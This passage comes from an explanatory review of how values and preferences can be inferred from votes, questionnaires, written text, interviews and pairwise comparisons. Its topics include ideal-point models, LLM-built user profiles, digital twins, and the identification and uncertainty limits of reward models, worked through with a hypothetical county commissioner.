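The first term in each line covers the period of real interest, and the second covers the time after it. For example, with v = 4 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| More lasting interest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
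| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 2 |

Both changes double the average session length, but one nearly triples the user's benefit and the other cuts it by more than half. The full distribution of session lengths would also be identical, because swapping p and q leaves it unchanged, so a platform could not tell which change it had made even from a perfect record of session lengths. If the platform kept raising p, the user's net benefit would fall to zero when sessions averaged eight items, and beyond that the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

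This is a theoretical model, not a finding about actual users, and it makes the normative assumption that the considered self's preferences are the real ones. Impulsive behavior can still be useful evidence under this model, because people may also value the content that hooks them, in which case longer sessions are a good sign up to a point. For the commissioner, the problem probably affects posts more than votes, since a late-night reply to a critic takes less thought than a vote on a published agenda.

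### Asking people directly

If interpreting behavior requires outside information, the person is an obvious source. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested this approach on the feeds of U.S. users of Twitter/X. A language model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expressed each of the 19 Schwartz values. Each user had a weight for every value, from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). The system multiplied each rating by the user's weight for that value and sorted the posts by the sum. For a user with weights of 0.5 on nature and −1 on achievement, a post rated 4 on nature and 1 on achievement would score 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1.

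In the first experiment, 141 participants filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They then saw pairs of unlabeled feeds drawn from their own accounts, one in Twitter's order and one ranked by a value they had rated highly, and picked the feed they thought reflected that value more. In the second, 250 participants used sliders to set the weights for values themselves, then tried to recognize the feed that followed their settings.

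| Experiment | How the feed was ranked | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| First | One value from the questionnaire | 76.1% |
| Second | One slider changed | 72.6% |
| Second | More than one slider changed | 61.5% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. People could therefore usually recognize a single value in a feed, but combinations were much harder. Accuracy also varied by value. Participants picked the right feed in nine of the ten trials on preserving nature but in only 47.1% of those on interpersonal conformity (avoiding upsetting others).

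For participants who could move all 19 sliders, the order of the new feeds was almost unrelated to the order of Twitter's. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones) was 0.06. Twitter's feeds most strongly expressed hedonism and stimulation, while the participants' settings gave the largest boost to values concerned with the welfare of others. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see.

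The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random order would also score near zero. Twitter's system mostly predicts engagement and is not designed to infer values, so the comparison doesn't show how well a method built for that purpose would do. Each participant took part in only one session, so the experiments cannot show whether people would prefer the new feeds in the long run.

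### Errors in self-description

Direct answers also contain errors, because people may describe themselves as they would like to be or as they would like others to see them. Subtracting each respondent's average score removes a general tendency to agree with everything, but it does little to correct exaggeration of particular values. If the commissioner exaggerates only the importance of nature, by one point, the average across 19 values rises by about 0.05, and the corrected score for nature is still about 0.95 too high.

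Honest answers can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of the questions changes how people report their values, and that people fail to see some of their own biases. Answers also depend on what the question is for. In the second feed experiment, participants' slider settings correlated with their questionnaire scores at only 0.39 on average. Part of that gap may be noise, but someone can care deeply about tradition without wanting to read about it every day.

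Filling in a questionnaire is also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. To read the answers as values, an analyst has to assume that people know themselves reasonably well and report what they know. A questionnaire does have the advantage that an assistant can ask again in different words, or show the person the resulting profile and invite corrections. The public record can also help check the answers, because it has different kinds of errors. If the commissioner claims to care about nature and once opposed a popular development to save a marsh, flattery is a less likely explanation for the answer.

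## The view that language models can read a richer profile from what people write

Votes and questionnaires describe a person in categories that someone else chose, but people write in their own words. Suppose the commissioner once posted about a grandfather who drained the lower field by hand, and about missing the frogs every spring since. That post has more bearing on the farmland question than a score of 0.6 on land protection. Supporters of the newest view believe that language models can turn such writing into a description that keeps what is particular to the person. Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) argue in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* that profiles made from a few fixed attributes, such as age, gender and nationality, flatten the differences between people and rely on stereotypes.

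### Positions from word counts

Political scientists were estimating positions from text long before language models could do it. Wordfish, which Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch published in 2008, uses only how often each author uses each word, and it assumes that all the texts concern a single issue. Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020), in *Text-Based Ideal Points*, extended the idea to texts on many topics. For a single topic, their model is

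Expected uses of a word = t × b × exp(θw)

Here t is how much of the text concerns the topic, b is how common the word is when the topic comes up, θ is the author's position, and w is how strongly use of the word changes with position. For example, if t × b = 2 and w = 0.7 for the word "wetland," a commissioner at θ = 1 would use it about four times in a speech on zoning, while one at θ = −1 would use it about once. The full model sums this expression over all topics. The computer estimates these quantities from the word counts, without votes or party labels.

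Vafa and colleagues compared their model's estimates of senators' positions from speeches in three U.S. Senates with estimates from votes. The correlations were 0.79 to 0.87, against 0.47 to 0.69 for Wordfish. When the two kinds of estimate disagreed, the one from speeches was sometimes better. Bernie Sanders ranked as the 17th most liberal senator by votes but the most liberal by speeches, partly because he voted against a bill to cut back government surveillance that he thought did not go far enough. Nearly all of the 30 Republicans who also voted no opposed any cuts, but a vote-based model treats their votes and Sanders's as the same.

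A model that estimates people's politics from word counts can miss whether they approve of what they mention. Jeff Sessions, a conservative, gave a speech attacking DACA, a program for immigrants who arrived as children. Liberals mention DACA far more often than conservatives do, so the speech moved Sessions's estimated position toward the center.

### Placing people with a language model

A language model can take into account disapproval in what a person writes. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) gave models one tweet at a time and asked for a score from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or "NA" if the tweet was not political. They placed each senator by averaging the scores of 100 tweets. With the best models, these averages correlated above 0.90 with positions from roll-call votes. On single tweets,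 the best models were about as accurate as the average of four human raters. Scoring 900 tweets cost $1.50, compared with £1,626 for the human ratings.

Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, had ChatGPT compare senators in pairs instead. Requests for a complete ranking often produced partial or inconsistent lists. For each of the 5,151 possible pairs, they gave ChatGPT the senators' names, parties and states and had it pick the more conservative one. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to convert the answers into a scale, which correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 overall but only 0.649 among Republicans.

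The comparison method also lets an analyst build a scale for an issue without using any votes on it. Wu and colleagues built one for gun control, which most sessions of Congress never vote on. It placed Sanders in the middle of the Democrats, although he was the most liberal senator on the general scale. It also predicted senators' votes on a 2022 gun law that came after the model's training data ended. In principle, an analyst could build a scale for "attachment to family land" in the same way.

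### Reading the text or recalling the author

Wu and colleagues gave the model no text to read, so their scale can only reflect what the model learned about each senator in training. They argue that the model was not simply repeating DW-NOMINATE scores, because the two scales sometimes differ sharply. Mitch McConnell, for example, is the 38th most conservative senator on DW-NOMINATE and the second most conservative on theirs. Their scale was also closer than DW-NOMINATE to the judgments of political activists. But this makes their scale partly a measure of reputation, and a model has little to recall about the reputation of a county commissioner.

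A method that uses text may still rely on recall if the model can identify the author. Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, found that telling a language model the source of a news article or video influences how it classifies the content. Le Mens and Gallego therefore withheld the authors' names, and in one test they used tweets posted after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 could not have memorized those tweets, but it might still have identified well-known politicians by their favorite themes.

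Removing names from the text itself is harder. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. About half of the posts contained a name or other clue that had to be replaced with a placeholder. Other politicians' names stayed in because many posts would make no sense without them. When either opposition leader attacked a political actor hidden by a placeholder, that actor was almost always Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister, so even the placeholder could hint at who wrote the post.

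A better test uses writers who are not famous. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, studied 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum. GPT-4o guessed each user's party from one text at a time and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then took a majority vote among each user's highest-confidence guesses.

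The table gives F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing would score 0.5 here, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

| Texts used | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.750 | 0.829 |
| Non-political | 0.685 | 0.799 |

The model is unlikely to have achieved these scores by recalling users' reputations. On Debate.org, users' writing about religion was almost as revealing as their writing about politics. But the test is easy in other respects, because the Reddit users were clear partisans by design and the model only had to choose between two parties.

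A written profile may also be less individual than it looks if the model bases it on a guess about the person's party. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, examined the internal activity of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. A random Republican tweet lay further along a single direction in that activity than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. Pushing the activity along this direction changed what the model wrote. A model might therefore infer from a post about duck hunting that the commissioner is a Republican, then fill in the profile with a typical Republican's opinions. The profile would then contain little more than a position on the left–right line.

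### Distilling ratings into a written profile

Sorensen and colleagues tested how much information a written profile preserves. They left the encoder, the model that writes the profiles, unchanged and trained only the decoder, which predicts ratings from those profiles. This kept the profiles in ordinary language, because training both models together could have produced a code that people couldn't read.

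The paper measures information by how much it improves the decoder's predictions. Suppose the decoder assigns a person's actual answer a probability of 0.50 with no information about them, 0.70 with their earlier ratings, and 0.64 with only the profile. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which gives 0.69, 0.36 and 0.45. The ratings reduce the penalty by 0.34 and the profile by 0.25, so the profile preserves about 73% of the usable information in the ratings.

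In the experiments, the profiles preserved more than 70% of the predictive information in the original ratings on all four large datasets, which covered American political opinions, hate speech, offensive chatbot conversations and moral judgments. In the moral dataset, each "rater" was a value, right or duty rather than a person. The original ratings still predicted better than the profiles, so an assistant with room for the ratings is more accurate if it keeps them.

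The profiles were more informative than demographics on every dataset that allowed the comparison except the survey of political opinions, where demographics that included political affiliation predicted answers better. Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups that shared a single profile. For political opinions and offensive conversations, eight shared profiles predicted answers about as well as individual profiles did. This weakens the claim that individual detail matters, at least on political questions. For hate speech and moral judgments, grouping people hurt prediction much more.

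A profile that accurately predicts a person's ratings may still describe the wrong values. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings and that the encoder may select one arbitrarily. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this problem, which remains even when the profile is written in English.

### Profiles from social media posts

People choose what to write in posts, whereas they give ratings in answer to a researcher's questions. Li and colleagues built 826 profiles, each from up to 100 posts by one user, drawn from a public set of 2 million posts on the social network Bluesky. A language model noted what each post suggested about its author. For example, it turned "I took 5,252 photos last night" into "Photography Lover." The model then removed duplicates and contradictions and wrote a short biography.

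Li and colleagues used these biographies to produce training data by having a large language model guess whether each person would like a particular book, film or news story. They trained five smaller models on the guesses, then tested them on other people's real histories from recommendation datasets. For comparison, they trained the same models on guesses about invented people.

The results for Qwen3 8B, one of the five models, are F1 scores. Lastfm is a music recommendation test, and PRISM is a dataset in which about 1,500 people ranked chatbot responses.

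| Test | No added training | Invented profiles | Bluesky profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.515 | 0.625 | 0.649 |
| Netflix films | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| News | 0.318 | 0.319 | 0.322 |
| Lastfm | 0.566 | 0.467 | 0.358 |
| PRISM | 0.707 | 0.718 | 0.721 |

Across the five models, the Bluesky profiles did better than the invented ones in 13 of 15 comparisons on books, films and news. But the invented profiles came from a simple prompt and tended to resemble one another. When Li and colleagues tried more carefully invented profiles on the Netflix test, the best came within 0.01 of the Bluesky profiles for both models tested.

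On Lastfm, training made all five models worse, whichever profiles they used. Almost a third of the Bluesky profiles contained no music-related words. The training data also had equal numbers of likes and dislikes, while 90% of the test items were dislikes, so the trained models predicted likes too often. On PRISM, the Bluesky profiles had no meaningful advantage over invented ones. Li and colleagues had to reduce the Bluesky profiles to PRISM's categories, such as age and birthplace, and 87.2% of the training examples then received the same label with either kind of profile. They attribute the result to this loss of detail, which is consistent with their argument against fixed attributes but does not test it.

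None of these tests shows that the profiles accurately describe what the Bluesky users value. Those users did not supply the test answers, and nobody asked them whether their biographies were right. The gains show that training on varied, realistic profiles helps a model predict what other people will like.

Two further checks do test the profiles against people's own posts. In the first, a language model found support in the original posts for 88.2% of the claims in a sample of 50 profiles. In the second, a model judged whether a new post came from the person in a profile and was right 82.8% of the time. Both results are good signs that the profiles summarize what people post about, but not that they capture why people post about it.

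In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test, although of personality rather than values. They gave GPT-4 and three open models people's own Facebook posts, had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would, and compared the scores with the person's real ones. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and longer samples of writing did not reliably help. Predictions were best for people near the middle of each trait, where an average guess is nearly right anyway. When given a person's true scores, GPT-4 could often produce matching answers, particularly on extraversion and neuroticism, so its difficulty was mostly in inferring the traits from the posts. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

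### Interviews and digital twins

The best results for individuals come from asking people to talk about themselves at length. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin as a model built from one person's real responses that answers new questions as that person would. Park and colleagues built such simulations by giving Claude Opus 5.5 transcripts of the two-hour interviews mentioned earlier, in which people told their life stories and gave their views on social issues.

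With the interview alone, the model's accuracy on the General Social Survey was 69.4%, compared with 72.8% when it also had survey answers. Researchers often divide such a figure by the self-consistency ceiling, here 79.5%, which turns 72.8% into 92%. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure.

Park and colleagues applied a stricter test by checking whether each simulation's answers were closer to those of its own person or to those of a generic simulation given no personal information. Simulations given only demographics matched the generic answers 75% of the time and the real person's 61% of the time. Simulations given interviews and surveys matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the real person's 73% of the time. This is good evidence that a detailed self-description preserves something individual.

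The benefit came mostly from what people said, not how they said it. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.7%, which supports the idea that a written profile can replace the original words. Accuracy was still 67.1% with a random 80% of each interview removed. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more.

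A larger set of tests, using the *Twin-2K-500* dataset, was much less encouraging. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected the data by asking 2,058 Americans 500 questions over four sessions. Digital twins built from these answers looked strong at first, with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers (*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, 2026).

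Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared their answers with those of their digital twins. They measured accuracy as closeness on the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.833.

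| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and economic preferences improved accuracy over demographics by only 0.002, which is not statistically significant. They improved the correlation more, which measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too, but at 0.2 the correlation was still weak.

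Correlations in this field need careful interpretation because researchers calculate them in two ways. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes comparing many people on one question from comparing one person's answers across many questions. The second kind of correlation can be high even when the twin has no information about the individual. If nearly everyone rates clean water above golf courses, a twin that gives the average answer to every question will match each person's pattern fairly well. For a personal assistant, the comparison across people is more revealing because it shows whether the twin captures how this commissioner differs from others.

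Park and colleagues' more encouraging result may be partly due to a newer model or to the interviews. The questions probably matter too, since the General Social Survey covers many of the subjects people discussed in their interviews, while Peng and colleagues deliberately chose new ones. Park and colleagues' simulations also did poorly at predicting how participants played economic games for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.28 when predicting the group's average choice for everyone. People repeating the games two weeks later differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21, so there was room for a good profile to reduce the error. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Both would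 be at stake for the commissioner in selling the family farm.

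## What choices can and cannot pin down

Even the simplest spatial model has an identification problem. An unlimited number of votes would still fit more than one set of positions, so the analyst has to add information or assumptions from outside the votes.

### Sign, unit and origin

In the first example of the spatial model, the probability of a yes vote was Φ(α + βθ), with α = 0, β = 1 and the commissioner at θ = 0.5. That gave 0.69, but many other combinations of α, β and θ give the same probability.

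| Version | θ | β | α | α + βθ | P(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Every sign flipped | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Every θ doubled, every β halved | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 3 added to every θ | 3.5 | 1 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

If the analyst flips, stretches, or shifts the scale in the same way for every member and every vote, the predictions stay the same. The analyst therefore cannot tell from the votes which end of the scale favors land protection, how long a unit is, or where zero lies.

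Two restrictions fix the origin and unit of a single scale. The analyst can set the average position to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, then choose the sign after seeing where people fall. Or the analyst can fix two people's positions in advance as anchors. In *Bayesian spatial voting model to characterize the legislative behavior*, Luque and Sosa (2021) did this for 91 Colombian senators and 417 votes. They put Jorge Robledo, from the only party in open opposition, at −1 and Roy Barreras, from the governing coalition, at 1.

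With K dimensions, each person has K coordinates and each vote has K weights. One can multiply everyone's position by any invertible K × K matrix and adjust the weights so that the model's predictions stay the same. The matrix has K² free numbers, and moving the origin adds K more, so the model needs K² + K = K(K+1) restrictions, a condition Douglas Rivers set out in 2003. Fixing the positions of K + 1 anchors supplies exactly this number, because each anchor has K coordinates. It also determines the signs, if the anchors are spread out enough (in two dimensions, the three anchors must not lie on one line).

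Other restrictions can leave the sign of a scale undetermined, or leave too much freedom. A two-dimensional model needs six restrictions. Setting both averages to 0, both standard deviations to 1 and the correlation to 0 supplies only five, so the analyst can still rotate the whole map. Suppose the commissioner is at (0.6, 0.8) and a vote has weights (1, 0). The product is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. After a rotation, the commissioner is at (1, 0) and the vote has weights (0.6, −0.8), which also gives 0.6. The commissioner scores high on two scales before the rotation, perhaps nature and tradition, but on only one after it. Personalized reward models that mix several shared scores have a similar ambiguity.

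An analyst can also stop the rotation by restricting which scales a vote can weigh on, as Jackman (2001) explains in *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*. For example, the analyst might assume that a vote on wetland buffers has no weight on the tradition scale. If that assumption is wrong, the scale may not measure tradition.

Anchors do not determine what a scale measures either. Luque and Sosa tried five pairs of anchors on simulated votes, from two legislators near the center to two extremists, and the model fitted about equally well with each pair. In the real votes, the scale mainly separated the opposition from everyone else, and they concluded that it was not ideological. A county board's best-known conservationist and best-known developer would make natural anchors, but the scale between them might still mostly reflect who gets along with the chair.

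### What anchors leave open

Suppose two commissioners both favor protecting land, one mildly and one strongly, and the board considers only measures so modest that both always vote yes. Their voting records are identical, so they get the same estimate. More votes on such measures would not show which of them cares more.

A value that was never at stake is even harder to estimate. With two scales, the model for each vote is Φ(α + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂). If the second scale is attachment to family land and no measure required a choice about it, β₂ is 0 for every vote. The commissioner's θ₂ could then be −5 or 5 without changing any prediction.

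Two values can also be impossible to separate even when both are at stake in every vote. If protecting farmland always served both nature and tradition, with equal weights, the votes would show only the sum of a commissioner's positions on the two values. A commissioner at 0.9 on nature and 0.3 on tradition would vote the same way as one at 0.3 on nature and 0.9 on tradition. But they might make different choices about the inherited farm if a conservation trust offered to buy it and restore the wetland.

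Estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the utility curve. The spatial model assumes that liking falls equally fast in both directions from a member's ideal point. If each member's liking could instead fall faster on one side than on the other, an analyst could place every yes option far to the left of everyone and every no option far to the right. Each vote would then depend on which way that member's liking falls faster. With enough freedom in the curves, any set of ideal points is consistent with any voting record, even on a single line.

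### Comparing people who faced different choices

To judge whether the commissioner cares more about land than most residents do, an assistant needs a common scale for people who vote on ordinances and people who never do.

A high correlation between two separate scales does not show that the positions on them match. Suppose the residents of three districts have average positions of −1, 0 and 1, and their representatives are at 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect, yet every representative is two units from the district's average. The political scientist Christopher Achen raised this objection in the 1970s against a study of representation by Warren Miller and Donald Stokes. *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?* (Lewis and Tausanovitch, 2013) examines the usual remedy, which is to estimate both groups' positions together using something they share.

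If the groups share no people and no items, the estimation splits into two unrelated problems, and either scale can shift or stretch without affecting the other. A shared item can connect them. Call a legislator's position on the legislators' own scale θ*, and suppose that the position on the residents' scale is θ = δ₁ + δ₂θ*. A survey question about a bill has α = 0 and β = 0.5 on the residents' scale. The roll call on the same bill has α = 0.25 and β = 1 on the legislators' scale. If both groups respond to the bill in the same way, then

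δ₂ = 1/0.5 = 2 and δ₁ = (0.25 − 0)/0.5 = 0.5

A legislator at 0.5 on the legislators' scale is therefore at 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 on the residents' scale.

A single shared item always gives a value for δ₂, even if the groups respond to it differently. With several items, the analyst can check whether the values agree. If one bill implies that δ₂ is 2 and another implies that it is 1, at least one of the bills means something different to residents than to legislators.

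Lewis and Tausanovitch ran this kind of check on two datasets from well-known studies. Stephen Jessee built the first, in which survey respondents read short descriptions of Senate bills, such as one requiring child safety locks with guns, and said how they would vote. The second, by Joseph Bafumi and Michael Herron, linked 8,219 respondents to 629 elected officials through 17 questions. For each dataset, Lewis and Tausanovitch compared a model that gave both groups the same α and β on the shared items with one that let α and β differ between the groups.

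| Data | Choices | Same α and β | Separate α and β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessee | All choices | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| Jessee | Legislators on shared items | 81.4% | 88.3% |
| Bafumi and Herron | All choices | 88.6% | 88.7% |
| Bafumi and Herron | Officials on shared items | 82.3% | 88.4% |

The percentages are the shares of choices that each model classified correctly. The model with common coefficients did much worse for officials on the shared items, which link the two groups. There were far more respondents than officials, so the common coefficients mostly fitted the respondents. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the models, so a researcher who checked only that would have missed the problem.

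In Jessee's data, imposing common coefficients worsened the fit about as much as moving all the legislators by half a standard deviation, or nearly doubling their spread. Anyone who accepts common coefficients despite the worse fit has little reason to rule out the shift or the wider spread, which would change many conclusions about who is close to whom.

Lewis and Tausanovitch suggest that survey respondents and legislators differ because respondents make quick judgments with little information and little at stake, while legislators have staff to explain the consequences. For legislators, a bill that looks like environmental policy may also really be about how energy money is divided among districts. A resident and a commissioner who both "vote" on a rezoning would differ in the same way. Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, warns that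 the standard method can produce pathological results and offers a model for checking how far the estimates depend on its assumptions.

People can serve as bridges too. Four members who moved from the House to the Senate helped link the two chambers in Bafumi and Herron's data. This works only if their views stayed the same when they moved, so researchers cannot also use these members to study whether the move changed their views.

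Comparisons between countries face the same difficulty. *Using Joint Scaling Methods to Study Ideology and Representation* places 11,245 survey respondents from eighteen Latin American countries on one scale, using their ratings of leaders known throughout the region, such as Fidel Castro, Hugo Chávez and Barack Obama. The ratings are comparable only if people in different countries judge these leaders on the same grounds. For example, a Venezuelan might have rated Chávez on the price of food, while a Chilean rated him on his ideology.

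### Reward, attention and defaults

The Bradley–Terry formula attributes every preference between two AI responses to a gap between their scores. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, allows for two other influences. If q is the probability that someone picks response i over response j, then

logit q = β(v_i − v_j) + η

Here logit q is the natural logarithm of q/(1 − q), and v is how good a response would seem to the person after careful thought. The multiplier β is how much attention the person pays to the difference in v, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the first or longer answer. With β = 1 and η = 0, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

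Suppose people compare two answers to the farmland question and choose the first 73% of the time, so that logit q = 1. All of the following fit perfectly:

| v_i − v_j | β | η | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | The first answer is somewhat better |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | It is much better, but the advantage is hard to notice |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | The answers are equally good, and people pick the first by default |
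| −2 | 0.5 | 2 | The first answer is worse, but the default outweighs this |

Collecting more comparisons would only measure the 73% more precisely. Xing proves that the same is true for any number of responses. For any assumed scores and levels of attention, some set of defaults will reproduce the observed probabilities exactly. This is a concrete case of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. A larger reward model has the same difficulty. A Bayesian starting assumption would favor one explanation, but not because of any evidence in the comparisons.

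If there are no defaults, the choices show which of two responses is better, but not by how much. A gap of any size can fit the choices, given a suitable β.

A standard reward model treats attention as the same for every comparison, so it can rank responses wrongly. In an example from Xing, three responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The difference between B and C is easy to see, while A's advantages are subtle. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first even though people usually prefer A to either alternative.

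Xing also looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If each model had a single score, the logit for A over B plus the logit for B over C would equal the logit for A over C. Departures from this rule accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the logits, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, and pooling voters with different tastes can also produce this pattern.

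Low attention also makes comparisons less informative. Suppose there are no defaults, β is known, and the aim is to tell which of two responses is better with at most a 5% chance of error. If β times the gap is 1, this takes at least 4 comparisons. If the product is 0.1, it takes at least 325. A single user is unlikely to compare the same two responses that many times.

How people make a choice can provide information that the choice alone does not. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but the time taken to make it was informative. People averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging bars is much simpler than judging advice, so response times may be less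 useful when people choose between AI responses. For the commissioner, meeting minutes and recordings might show how long the board discussed a measure, which a list of votes does not.

### What two outside thresholds add

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a different gap in preference data and show how to close it. In their model, each response has a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which reflects how much people disagree about the response. The probability that someone prefers response 1 to response 2 is

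P = Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²))

P is 0.92 when the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, and also when the means are 2 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1. Adding a constant to both means doesn't change P either. As with ideal points, choice probabilities don't determine the scale's origin or unit.

Fang and colleagues supply them by judging each response on its own against two fixed thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, which might stand for "acceptable" and "good." Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of judgments above each threshold. A share of 50% gives z = 0, and a share of 84% gives z = 1. Since z₁ = (r − τ₁)/s and z₂ = (r − τ₂)/s, subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

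s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

For example, suppose τ₁ = 0 and τ₂ = 1. If 84% of people find an answer acceptable and 50% find it good, then s = 1/(1 − 0) = 1 and r = 1. If 98% find another answer acceptable and 50% find it good, then z₁ is about 2, so s is about 0.5 and r is again 1. The two answers are equally good on average, but people agree more about the second.

The proof assumes that rewards are normally distributed. In simulations, the method recovered both the means and the standard deviations, while models trained only on comparisons did not. It also improved reward models on four real datasets in which annotators often disagreed. But the threshold judgments in those tests came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the resulting unit depends on those models' standards of quality.

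The two thresholds do not solve Xing's problem. If people habitually rate long answers as good, that default raises r along with everything else. Thresholds are also risky for comparing users, because one person's "good" may be another's "acceptable." They would then fail as a bridge, just as the shared items Lewis and Tausanovitch tested did.

### How uncertain a position is

Even when a position is identified, a limited record can only estimate it. The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, which is roughly how much the estimate would vary if the person faced the same choices again with new random influences. When the model is right and the record is long, the true position lies within about two standard errors of the estimate 95% of the time. There are three common ways to calculate it:

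- In a Bayesian analysis, the standard deviation of a person's plausible positions plays the role of the standard error.
- In a parametric bootstrap, the computer uses the fitted model to simulate new votes, estimates the positions again, and repeats this many times. The standard error is the spread of the results.
- The third method uses the curvature of the likelihood, meaning how sharply the probability of the record falls as one moves away from the best estimate. A sharper peak means a smaller standard error.

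*Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) develops a fast version of the curvature method. On simulated votes by 400 legislators on 1,000 bills, it closely matched the bootstrap, and its 95% intervals contained the true position about 95% of the time. An earlier shortcut gave intervals that were too narrow for most legislators. In real votes from the 113th Congress, standard errors were larger for members who were far from the center or had missed more votes. Luque and Sosa found the same in Colombia.

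For members of Congress, who each cast hundreds of votes, the standard error of a NOMINATE position is often between 0.03 and 0.08, on a scale that runs roughly from −1 to 1. The commissioner in the example, who voted yes, yes and no, has an estimated position of 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.85 by the curvature method. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −1.1 to 2.3. If positions are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 85% of people fall in that range.

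If the model uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one, each choice adds β²P(1 − P) to the total information about a person's position, where P is the probability of a yes. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of that total, so it shrinks as the record grows. With β = 1, a choice at even odds adds 0.25, and one that the person would make nine times in ten adds only 0.09.

| Record | Standard error, all choices at even odds | Standard error, all choices at 90–10 |
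|---|---|---|
| 11 choices (average respondent in Jessee's survey) | 0.60 | 1.01 |
| 200 choices (the commissioner's votes) | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 506 choices (average senator in Jessee's data) | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The table treats α and β as known for every choice. That is a reasonable approximation for the Senate, where about a hundred votes on each measure help estimate them. A county board casts far fewer, so the commissioner's real uncertainty is considerably larger than 0.14 or 0.24.

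A Bayesian estimate can look more precise than this because it includes a starting assumption about people in general. Suppose 11 choices at even odds put someone at 1.0 with a standard error of 0.60, and the analyst assumes that people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Combining the two moves the estimate to about 0.73 and reduces the uncertainty to 0.52. The added precision comes from the assumption. For a value that no choice tested, such as attachment to family land, the estimate would be the starting assumption itself, 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An assistant that used the 0 and ignored the standard deviation would treat the commissioner as average on tradition, although the votes contain no evidence about it.

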